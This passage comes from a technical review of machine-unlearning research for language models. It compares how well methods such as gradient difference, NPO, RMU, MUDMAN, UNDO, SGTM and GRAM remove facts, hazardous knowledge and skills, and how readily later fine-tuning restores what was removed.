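Gradient difference, PDU and NPO probably never removed the Salem topic properly. Joint removal left even more Salem knowledge than sequential removal did, with 96% remaining under gradient difference and PDU and 92% under NPO. In the sequential runs, that knowledge could have come back during the third and fourth removals, as biology did when gradients conflicted, but joint removal has no later steps to bring it back. Most of what remained showed up in reverse questions, where the model only had to recognise the witch trials from a description.

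Gradient difference seems to have worked less well on a late removal. It left 60% of the Spears facts when it removed the topics one after another, but only 12% when it removed them all at once. The three earlier removals may have made the model harder to change in the intended way, which is the forward failure that Shi, Xu and colleagues found in image classifiers.

JensUn may have had a true rebound. When Peleg and colleagues used it to remove *Challenger* alone, none of the topic's facts were accessible, but 24% were accessible at the end of the sequence. Some of the single-topic runs trained for half as long, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. These runs also suggest that damage around *Challenger* grew slowly. Average accuracy on its retained questions started at 51.1%. Under gradient difference, it was 45.2% after that removal alone and 43.1% after all four. Under JensUn++,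 the corresponding figures were 50.5% and 48.2%.

### Relearning after joint removal

Peleg and colleagues compared the five methods' resistance to relearning only on the models that had unlearned all four topics at once. They fine-tuned each model on the retain questions from its own training, none of which asks for a target fact, until it answered more than 90% of them correctly.

| Facts left before → after relearning (%) | Llama | Ministral | Qwen |
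|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient difference | 38 → 62 | 36 → 53 | 53 → 57 |
| NPO | 35 → 51 | 62 → 54 | 43 → 39 |
| PDU | 62 → 66 | 64 → 71 | 38 → 62 |
| JensUn | 8 → 18 | 20 → 45 | 4 → 20 |
| JensUn++ | 8 → 11 | 0 → 23 | 10 → 12 |

JensUn++ had the lowest rate after relearning in every model. In Ministral, however, relearning recovered almost a quarter of the facts, though their removal had looked perfect. Those facts had remained in the weights, hidden by the model's refusals.

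The small changes under NPO and PDU are less reassuring than they look. Under both methods, Llama had already learned about 94% of the retain answers during the removal, compared with 47% under JensUn++, so the extra fine-tuning had little left to change. A fairer test would fine-tune every model on material that none of them had seen.

Relearning also makes JensUn look weaker than it did in its first evaluation. Singh and colleagues removed their target facts over a longer run of 400 steps, then fine-tuned the model on the retain set, and found only 3% of the facts still accessible. Their test used paraphrases but no systematic reverse or indirect questions.

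### From narrow topics to broad skills

Each topic in SUITE is a list of 25 facts, and a model can sensibly refuse a question about any of them. A skill such as arithmetic has no such list, and people also use it inside other tasks, so a model that refused to do arithmetic would fail at tasks the developer wanted to keep. The biology results from Rinberg and colleagues suggest that losses near the target also occur when the target is a whole field, but that field is still knowledge, and their questions only test recall.

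If the pattern carries over to skills, removing coding should do the most damage to closely related skills, such as following pseudocode or formal logic, and these losses would mostly not show up in MMLU scores. Developers would need both a graded set of tests like SUITE's tiers and retain data drawn from the nearest tier. Reverse questions also have a counterpart for skills, such as asking a model to recognise a sorting program that it can no longer write.

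The four topics are also largely unrelated. Witch trials and shuttle disasters probably share far fewer of a model's internal components than coding and arithmetic do, so the modest differences between removing topics one after another and removing them all at once could be much larger for related skills. Peleg and colleagues did not test coding or arithmetic after the removals.

They also removed the topics in only one of the 24 possible orders, so it is hard to separate the effect of a topic's position from the effect of the topic itself, except where the joint runs help. They report a single-topic removal only for *Challenger*, so readers cannot calculate whether the four removals together do more damage than the sum of the damage each does alone. Four removals may also be too few to show when a method breaks down, since some methods in the ten-book study did so only later.

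## Fine-tuning, editing or compressing a model after removal

After a removal, developers often fine-tune the model for particular customers, correct outdated facts in it or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Many experiments have tested whether such changes bring back what was removed, mostly in models that had lost facts or hazardous knowledge. There is much less evidence on whether a removal makes a model worse at learning something new, and the most detailed results come from models that had lost knowledge of hazardous biology rather than a skill.

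### Combining a removal with edits and compression

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) tested 417 combinations of unlearning, knowledge editing (which changes single facts) and compression, mainly on Llama-3-8B. Unlearning targeted the hazardous biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP. The compression methods either pruned individual weights or stored each weight in fewer bits. The combinations mixed different kinds of change, so they don't show what happens when one removal follows another.

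The study measures order-free error, which is the shortfall from a perfect score when developers apply the two changes in the better order, and order sensitivity, which is the difference between the scores in the two orders. For example, if edits score 0.90 for success when developers unlearn first and edit second, but 0.60 in the reverse order, the order-free error is 0.10 and the order sensitivity is 0.30.

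The paper's text defines the first measure as the error in the better order, but its first formula uses the worse order, which would give an error of 0.40 in this example. The published scores match the text's definition. When gradient ascent was combined with edits made by a LoRA adapter, the error was 0.00 and the sensitivity 1.00, so the edits worked perfectly in one order and failed completely in the other. The formula would have given an error of 1.00. The results below therefore use the better order.

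How much the order mattered depended on the unlearning method. With gradient difference, edits made by ordinary fine-tuning had a success score of 0.99 in the better order and 0.32 in the worse. With RMU, the order changed edit success by at most 0.01 for all three editing methods. The edits mostly left the forgetting intact. The one large exception was gradient difference combined with LoRA edits, which left accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, at 30% in one order and 54% in the other.

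Compression generally made unlearning harder, and it was usually better to unlearn first. When the researchers applied gradient difference and then pruned a quarter of the weights with a method called Wanda, accuracy on WMDP was 35%. When they pruned first, it was 52%. MMLU differed by only about 1 point between the two orders, so it gave a developer no reason to prefer either. But a bad order did sometimes show in MMLU scores, which differed by 14 to 22 points when the researchers combined gradient difference with edits.

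RMU's low sensitivity to order may not carry over to a series of removals. The edited facts were unrelated to hazardous biology, but successive removals may target related abilities. RMU did badly when Wu and colleagues used it to remove one school science after another.

### Hidden or gone

Fine-tuning a model on the removed material is an unreliable test of whether the material is still there, because the training can teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. They tried to remove all the facts, then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If the model regains the facts it wasn't fine-tuned on, they must have remained in its weights.

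They defined the recovery rate as

$$\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the untrained facts, after fine-tuning}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the same facts, after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

For facts that Llama-3-8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, provided that unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this rate a little. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. With the 25% expected from guessing subtracted from both scores, the rate would be 79%. A model that had lost the facts would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%.

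Facts learned by fine-tuning were harder to recover after some removal methods. Deeb and Roger taught a model randomly generated birthdays and then removed them. The recovery rate was below 35%, roughly what guessing would give, after gradient difference or training on random wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU. They tried only one such dataset, but the result matters for the long runs of removals because the models in the ten-book and 300-request experiments were also fine-tuned on the material just before it was removed. Coding and arithmetic come from pretraining, so their removal may be less durable than those experiments suggest.

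Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding. Skills are hard to test this way because training on one part of a skill also improves the rest. For example, a model trained on loops in one set of exercises gets better at loops everywhere. The remaining option is to compare the model with one that never learned the target, as *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does for knowledge graphs (facts stored as links between things).

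### Harmless data that restores removed facts

Removed facts can also return when the new training data contain none of them. This happened to some facts in the relearning tests on SUITE's four topics, and FIT also tested for it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that data on the same topic as the removed facts lose most of their advantage in restoring them when the number of training steps is equal. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless placeholder text restored about as much as text about the books. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that the danger comes mainly from on-topic data, a result the paper attributes largely to on-topic datasets that were sometimes larger and so gave the model more training steps.

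Yoon and colleagues removed facts about ten of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7b-chat, then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. The name questions consistently restored more of the ten authors' full names, even though they involved none of the same people and only their wording was close to that of the test questions. When the facts had been removed with 50 steps of gradient ascent, a little training on the name questions brought names back, while training on the other facts restored none.

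Yoon and colleagues explain this by splitting each answer into a standard phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning made the phrase much less probable but had less effect on the name. Fine-tuning on similar sentences then restored the phrase, and the name came back with it. When they rewrote the forget questions in varied wording before the removal, no names returned in the same test after 50 unlearning steps. The model's average score on the facts it was meant to keep was also higher, at 0.31 instead of 0.16.

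If this applies to skills, removing arithmetic using only GSM8K problems might mostly suppress the habit of answering word problems with worked solutions. Fine-tuning on physics problems in the same style could then restore arithmetic. The retain set of a later removal could also restore it, as may have happened in Xie and colleagues' repair of arithmetic. A varied forget set, with equations, tables, invoices and multiple-choice questions as well as word problems, would be an easy precaution. No experiment covered here tests this precaution on a skill.

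There is also some evidence that the new training directly reverses the removal. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that in networks representing logical clauses, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost entirely along the direction of the erasure, but in reverse, which undid it. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker reversal in a language model. After removal by NPO, fine-tuning changed the weights in a direction with a cosine of −0.41 to the unlearning change, so it partly cancelled the removal.

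### Learning six new tasks after a removal

Wang and colleagues' main experiment gives evidence on both questions. They removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, then fine-tuned separate copies on six harmless tasks, including grade-school mathematics, sorting news stories and judging the tone of film reviews. Their own method, invariant unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to an ordinary unlearning objective:

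$$L_{\mathrm{ILU}}(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{unlearn}}(\theta) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial L(D,\,w\cdot\theta)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $D$ is an unrelated dataset, usually GSM8K, and $w\cdot\theta$ is the model with its output scores multiplied by $w$. The penalty is large if slightly rescaling these scores would change the model's error on $D$. Keeping the penalty small is meant to make later fine-tuning less likely to disturb the removal.

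The table gives averages over the six tasks. The biology score during fine-tuning is the average of three checkpoints.

| Zephyr-7B-beta (accuracy in %) | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | Hazardous biology during fine-tuning | New tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 64 | 63 | 82.5 |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 82.4 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 | 82.3 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 80.3 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 44 | 81.2 |

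RMU removed the most biology knowledge, but fine-tuning on harmless data restored about 84% of it. A smaller share came back after NPO, which had removed only half as much. Adding ILU prevented most of the recovery. ILU was less effective when the researchers briefly fine-tuned the models on a small sample of the removed material. Accuracy then returned to the original model's 64% with RMU alone and rose to 46% with RMU and ILU.

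The last column shows little sign that removal makes a model worse at learning. RMU caused no measurable loss. NPO lowered scores by about 2 points on average, with the largest drop, 4 points, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version unlearned with NPO did slightly better than the original on all five non-mathematics tasks.

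However, these are fairly weak tests of learning. Wang and colleagues trained until accuracy levelled off, so a model that learned more slowly could still finish with the same score. Most of the tasks involve sorting or comparing short texts, which a 7-billion-parameter model can nearly do already, and none depends much on hazardous biology. A model without arithmetic would probably struggle to learn bookkeeping, even if it learned to sort news well.

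A method could resist relearning by making the model hard to train on anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) tries to prevent relearning without this side effect. During the removal, its method applies the same simulated relearning step to the protected model and to a reference model, so that it doesn't penalise changes that any useful training would cause. It then chooses among candidate versions by giving each a short trial on new tasks. In all twelve settings, the resulting model relearned less than a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning, and it learned new tasks better. The average reduction in relearning was 28.8 points when the fine-tuning data included a tenth of the forget set, and 9.9 points when the data were harmless.

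Shi and colleagues use "plasticity collapse" to mean a model's declining ability to carry out further removals, which is a different problem. They studied removals with no new training in between, but note that fresh training data between requests helps keep a model useful. A series of removals in a product that also gets regular updates might therefore do less damage than the long runs did. The same updates could also bring the removed abilities back.

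### Removing Python from a model that is about to relearn it

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few relearning experiments on a skill. The researchers removed Python from three small models, with 14 million to about 1 billion weights, while trying to preserve performance on Wikipedia text. They stripped comments from the code so that the removal would not also target English.

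MUDMAN is based on the hypothesis that removals fail because ordinary unlearning deactivates the components behind a skill early on, after which the gradient no longer reaches them. It therefore trains a copy of the model on the forget set, which should keep those components active. It calculates the unlearning gradient on the copy and applies it to the main model. It also rescales each gradient to a fixed length, because the gradients otherwise shrink and the removal slows down.

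The most important part is a filter that the researchers call disruption masking. If $g_{u,i}$ is the unlearning gradient for weight $i$ and $g_{r,i}$ is the gradient of the loss on retained text, MUDMAN uses

$$g_i = \begin{cases} g_{u,i} & \text{if } g_{u,i} \text{ and } g_{r,i} \text{ have the same sign,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In an invented example with three weights, the unlearning gradient is (3, −2, 1) and the retain gradient is (0.5, 1, 0.2). The signs differ on the second weight, so the update sets that entry to zero and uses (3, 0, 1). With a step size of 0.01, the retained loss changes by about −0.01 × (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2) = −0.017. Both terms in the sum are positive, so a small enough step can't raise the loss on the text used to compute the retain gradient.

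Sondej and colleagues scored each method by the model's prediction error on Python after a fixed amount of relearning. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against simulated attacks, and disruption masking accounts for most of the improvement. They left out TAR's first stage, so the full version might have done better. They also tuned every method against the same kind of relearning used for the final score, and a different kind of fine-tuning might recover more of the removed skill.

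They kept the damage to retained text small by rejecting any run that raised the loss on Wikipedia text by more than 0.05, equivalent to a 5% rise in perplexity. When they removed biology in a separate experiment, they allowed the MMLU score to fall by at most 1 point, excluding questions on biology and health. But they did not test the model by running programs or setting arithmetic problems. Wikipedia contains few sums, so the limit on Wikipedia loss would have done little to protect arithmetic.

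The same filter might help with a series of removals. When removing arithmetic after coding, a developer could also block every weight change that would improve the model's coding. Each new condition would leave fewer weights free to change, as happens when COP stores directions from earlier removals. Sondej and colleagues tested only one removal per model.

### Stopping too soon

Another explanation for relearning is that most methods stop before the removed answer is as unlikely as it would be in a model that had never learned it. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, measured this with the margin of the correct token,

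$$m = \log p(\text{correct token}) - \log p(\text{most probable other token}).$$

If a model gives 50% probability to the correct token and 5% to its closest rival, the margin is about 2.3. If unlearning changes these to 10% and 30%, the margin is about −1.1. The model now gives the wrong answer, but the correct token is still a close second, and a little fine-tuning could make it the most likely again.

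Yin and colleagues applied 14 unlearning methods to Llama-3 models of three sizes and compared the resulting models with reference models that had never seen the forget set. They measured the margin at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. The unlearned model's margin was higher than the reference model's in 41 of 42 cases, and the exception was a model that had collapsed. Models whose margins were further above the reference also tended to relearn more, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 for the three sizes.

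For NPO, this happens because its push against an answer weakens as the answer becomes improbable, which lets training on the retain set hold the margin where it is. Yin and colleagues' remedy, margin calibration, is a short extra round of training after the removal. Its push depends on how far the margin is above the reference rather than on the answer's probability, so it continues after NPO's has faded. A second term discourages changes in how the model answers general instructions.

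To test relearning, they fine-tuned the models on 20 of the forgotten TOFU questions, then measured the word overlap between the models' answers to the other forgotten questions and the correct answers. In the smallest model, the average overlap after this training was 0.41 without margin calibration and 0.18 with it. Calibration reduced recovery in all 97 comparisons across models, datasets and random seeds. Given Yoon and colleagues' results, some of the recovered overlap may just be phrasing that many TOFU answers share.

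In the smallest model, calibration reduced the average score for retained TOFU knowledge and related tests from 0.27 to 0.11. RMU with calibration had almost the lowest word overlap after relearning, 0.029, but its retained score was zero, so it had probably damaged the model broadly instead of removing only the target knowledge. MMLU was again much less sensitive, and scores in the two larger models stayed within 3 points for 11 of the 14 methods. Calibration also needs a reference model trained without the forget set, which developers rarely have. A version without this reference model resisted relearning almost as well, but it reduced the retained score further, to 0.07.

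Their results also raise doubts about how far ILU's protection extends. After the same relearning, NPO scored practically the same without ILU (0.348) as with it (0.343). Wang and colleagues had found a clear benefit, but mostly against harmless fine-tuning, on a different model and when removing hazardous knowledge. A removal that survives harmless fine-tuning may still fail when someone trains the model on examples of what was removed.

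### Copying a model without its multiplication

The methods so far all try to make the edited weights harder to restore. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues instead moved the wanted abilities into other weights. They trained a model with 300 million weights on English text and a million arithmetic examples, written as equations or word problems. They then removed multiplication and division while trying to keep addition and subtraction.

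Their first experiment shows why changing a model's answers isn't enough to remove a skill. They trained an "oracle" on the same kind of data as the original model, but without any multiplication or division. They then trained the original model to imitate the oracle's output probabilities until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both models on multiplication and division, the imitator regained the skill much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same oracle, learned at about the oracle's speed.

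The original model only had to change enough to give different answers, so most of its machinery for multiplication could survive unused. The model that started from random weights never had that machinery and could learn only from the oracle's outputs, which showed no ability to multiply.

Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher for distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Their best teacher came from MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens on the forget set. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 1.3% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction. The distillation data still included multiplication problems, but a teacher that gives every answer the same probability doesn't show the student which one is correct.

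A poorer teacher produced a student that resisted relearning less well. The RMU teacher, for example, had 6.8% accuracy on the removed operations and only about 62% on the retained ones. Removal was also sensitive to the learning rate. With gradient difference, a rate of 0.000007 left accuracy on multiplication and division at 83%, while 0.000008 reduced it to 1.5%. At 0.00002, accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 18%.

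Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. This method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random starting weights. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The damage affects wanted and unwanted abilities alike, but the teacher's answers help to rebuild only the wanted ones. More damage gave more resistance and took longer to repair. For arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only when $\alpha$ reached about 0.55.

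### What the copy costs

At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation that retraining needed. It can still take much more computation than removal alone. MaxEnt removal took 10 training steps, while distilling into a fresh model took up to 1,000, as many as training the original. At $\alpha = 0.6$, repairing the arithmetic model used about a fifth of the original training data.

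The model also loses some of the ability it was meant to keep. Lee and colleagues usually stopped the repair once the student reached 95% of the teacher's score on addition and subtraction. The teacher scored 79.5%, so a student could stop at about 75.5%. That is 12 points below the original model, with about 8 points lost in the removal and 4 in the copying.

UNDO reduced general ability much more when it was used to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model. The model originally scored 55% on MMLU. After damage and repair, its score fell to 49% with $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% with $\alpha = 0.35$ and 25%, the level of guessing, with $\alpha = 0.6$. UNDO still slowed relearning at the mildest setting, but it balanced forgetting and general ability no better than other methods did.

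Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining tokens as the small arithmetic model, the repair would take about 400 billion tokens, over 1,300 times as many. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could unlearn first and avoid most of this extra training.

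The experiment also tested only simple arithmetic. Multiplication used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives only 400 possible problems, and the division problems reversed them. The model could have memorised all the answers. A general procedure for long multiplication might be harder to remove, or harder to separate from addition, which long multiplication uses at every step.

Multiplication and division are arguably two skills, but Lee and colleagues removed them together and reported one combined score, so the experiment can't show whether one removal affected the other. For a series of removals, a developer could in principle distil only once, after the last. The student would learn from whatever the final teacher could still do, so if removing arithmetic had restored some of a previously removed coding ability, the student would probably inherit it.

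## Skills placed in separable modules during pretraining

Unlearning starts from a finished model, in which wanted and unwanted abilities already share weights. A developer who knows before training which abilities may need to be removed can keep them separate from the rest. The simplest way is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted documents out of the training data. A model that was never trained on virology papers has no suppressed knowledge from them for fine-tuning to restore, so researchers usually treat a filtered model as the standard that other removal methods should match.

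Filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of abilities, and it depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project, which filtered hazardous biology out of training data, used a classifier that caught 98% of the hazardous material. But only 44% of what the classifier flagged was hazardous, and the filter discarded over 8% of the training data.

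### From gradient routing to SGTM

Gradient routing trains on all the data but controls which weights learn from which text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the model's predictions during training unchanged and mask only the gradients. If $a$ is a layer's activations and $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones, the layer passes on

$$m\odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a),$$

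where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals $a$, so the prediction stays the same, but no learning signal passes back through the neurons where $m=0$. In their main procedure, the researchers add extra neurons to a model, route the unwanted text to them during training, and delete them afterwards.

"Gradient Routing" tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention forests or trees as the target. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. The paper attributes routing's advantage to "absorption", in which the extra neurons learn useful features from labelled stories and the model then uses those features on unlabelled forest stories too. This leaves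 little error for the rest of the network to correct, so it learns less about forests.

The removal was less selective in their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the routed neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. The removal looked selective only after brief further training on web text to repair the damage. When they then retrained the model on two biology documents, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

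Selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method of Shilov and colleagues, is a stricter version. It reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the target and treats each training example in one of three ways:

- On text labelled as the target, the whole model makes the prediction but only the reserved weights learn.
- On some of the other text, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the remaining weights learn to work without them.
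- On everything else, including unlabelled target text, the whole model trains as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues did this to remove Spanish, which is closer to a skill than most targets in this field, from a 64-million-weight model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network.

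They also removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring biology to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a strictly filtered model, compared with only 50 after RMU. Their method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Each experiment removed only one target.

### One core and four modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several targets. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each feed-forward layer a large core and one small module per domain. The layer's output is

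$$h_{\mathrm{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\mathrm{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the core, which is always on, so $m_1 = 1$. The others, $E_2$ to $E_N$, are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (a family of programming languages), a developer who wants only virology and Lisp adds the outputs of the core and those two modules. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ profiles.

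The modules specialise because each batch of training text runs and updates only certain parts of the model.

| Text in the batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General, usually | Core | Core |
| General, with probability $p_{\mathrm{cr}}$ | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core with probability $p_{\mathrm{as}}$ |

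The second row is needed because a module trained only on its own domain would disturb the model's predictions on general text whenever it was left on. "Core" in the last column includes everything the domains share, such as the attention layers. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary by Anthropic, which partnered with AE Studio on the work, describes a simpler scheme in which the general weights stay frozen on virology text. In the main experiment, however, $p_{\mathrm{as}}$ was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the domain batches.

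As with the boxes in Key Space Detection, the order of removal can't matter, but with GRAM a developer can delete the modules before releasing the weights. However, the developer must choose the domains before pretraining, and GRAM can't remove an ability that has no module of its own.

### What a compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues score their models by compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline of the same size trained normally on all the data. If $\ell(M,D)$ is the loss of model $M$ on domain $D$, and $L_D^{-1}(\ell)$ is the training step at which the baseline reached loss $\ell$, then

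$$\mathrm{CR}(M,D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M,D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\mathrm{baseline}},D)\big)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the domain as well as the finished baseline does. The researchers found the steps by fitting a curve of the form $L_D(s) = A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$ to the baseline's loss during training.

In an invented example, let $A = 6$, $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and let the baseline train for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is $6 \times 10{,}000^{-0.1} \approx 2.39$. Suppose switching off a module gives a loss of 2.56. The baseline reached that loss at step $(6/2.56)^{10} \approx 5{,}000$, so the compute ratio is 0.5.

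The loss in this example rose by only 7%, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half of the ability is gone. The useful comparison is with a filtered model's ratio, since zero is an unrealistic target for a removed domain when any model learns something about viruses from general text.

### Four domains in an 800-million-weight model

The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four domains. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp from the general code. They compared GRAM with three alternatives.

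The filtering experiment used five separately trained models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one domain each. The LoRA comparison used a model trained on general text and then frozen, with one adapter per domain trained on top. Removing a domain from this model means leaving out its adapter.

The third alternative was unlearning by maximum entropy, which starts from a model trained on everything. The method comes from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), and it also produced the best teacher in the experiment that copied a model without its multiplication. Its loss rewards evenly spread probabilities on the forget set and continues ordinary training on the retain set:

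$$L_{\mathrm{ME}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[H(p_\theta)\big] + \lambda\,L(D_r,\theta), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v).$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With the 50,304 tokens used here, the entropy $H$ can't exceed about 10.8, so this loss has a lower limit.

To test whether removed knowledge was really gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed domain, about half a million tokens, and kept the best result. The table gives averages over the five profiles, based on figures Roland and colleagues published with the paper.

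| Compute ratio | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Maximum entropy seemed to remove the most, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of what had been removed, as it did after most ordinary unlearning. Maximum entropy was the only unlearning method in the comparison, so the table doesn't show how GRAM would compare with methods built to resist relearning.

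GRAM removed about as much as filtering but was somewhat easier to reverse. Its score rose by 0.087 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.048 for filtering, and the 90% confidence intervals for the two final scores don't overlap. A likely cause is that the core also learns from the domain batches. In a smaller model trained on stories, raising $p_{\mathrm{as}}$ from 0 to 1 increased the score after fine-tuning from 0.78 to 0.97 and the score on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, so a developer has to balance isolation against quality.

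GRAM outperformed filtering on retained domains, but the comparison was uneven. Roland and colleagues sampled the domain text three or four times as often for GRAM, and GRAM's core could also learn from all four domains at once.

The ratio varied widely across the removed domains. With only the virology module on, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The LoRA model was never trained on data from the removed domains, and its scores were similar, at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. Most of the spread therefore comes from how much a model learns about each domain from general text, not from how well GRAM isolates the domain.

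Lisp is the only one of the four that is clearly a skill, and GRAM removed it best. But the general data included 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages, so the core could presumably still program and probably lacked only Lisp's unusual syntax and vocabulary. Roland and colleagues did not try removing all coding, which would mean routing about 15% of the training data into a module a tenth as wide as the core.

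### Removing several domains at once

The clearest evidence on interference comes from the story model, which had 26 million weights and modules for four of 48 story topics. Removing one topic had practically no effect on the removal of another. With all four modules off, the compute ratio for stories about deadlines was 0.612. With one of the other three modules on, it was between 0.612 and 0.620. Across the four topics, changing which other modules were on moved a removed topic's score by at most 0.016, which is within the noise.

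The model also kept writing fluently with a module turned off. When a story opened with a boy hearing a strange whirring outside his home before dawn, the model continued it with a small glowing alien if the module for alien stories was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields if it was off.

In the 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues compared a profile that kept only virology with one that kept all four domains. GRAM never ran more than one module at a time during training.

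| Compute ratio | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General text | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.761 |
| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| Lisp | 0.070 | 0.843 | 0.103 | 0.844 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.790 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 | 0.601 | 0.829 |

With GRAM, virology performance stayed about the same whether the other three modules were on or off. The general text score was slightly lower with all of them on, though the confidence intervals overlap. Removing more domains therefore did no cumulative damage here and may have helped a little.

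The LoRA adapters interfered with one another. The virology score fell from 0.951 to 0.780 when the other three adapters were added, and the cybersecurity score was barely higher with its adapter than without it. Each adapter was trained alone on the frozen model, so none had adjusted to the others' changes. GRAM's core, by contrast, was trained with random modules switched on, which may explain the difference, though Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for it. Their published scores cover only six of the sixteen profiles and include none for pairs or triples of modules.

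They also increased the number of story topics with their own modules from 4 to 20. Scores stayed near 0.88 on the remaining topics and near 0.9 on retained ones. Forgetting became modestly weaker, as scores on removed topics tended to rise with the number of modules. Those scores were between about 0.65 and 0.74 before fine-tuning and between 0.71 and 0.84 after it.

Roland and colleagues attribute the rise to having less data per topic, because the 20 topics shared the same fifth of the training text that the first four had shared. The choice of topics could also matter, since they added topics in alphabetical order and some are much harder to remove than others. In the earlier run with four topics, the score with the module off was 0.61 for deadlines but 0.90 for bygone eras, and the gap was almost the same with filtering. A few topics that are hard to remove could therefore raise the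 average without any loss of isolation.

Increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20 barely affected general performance, whereas several weight-changing methods severely damaged a model by the fourth or fifth removal. The comparison is rough, because a tiny model trained on children's stories has little general ability to lose.

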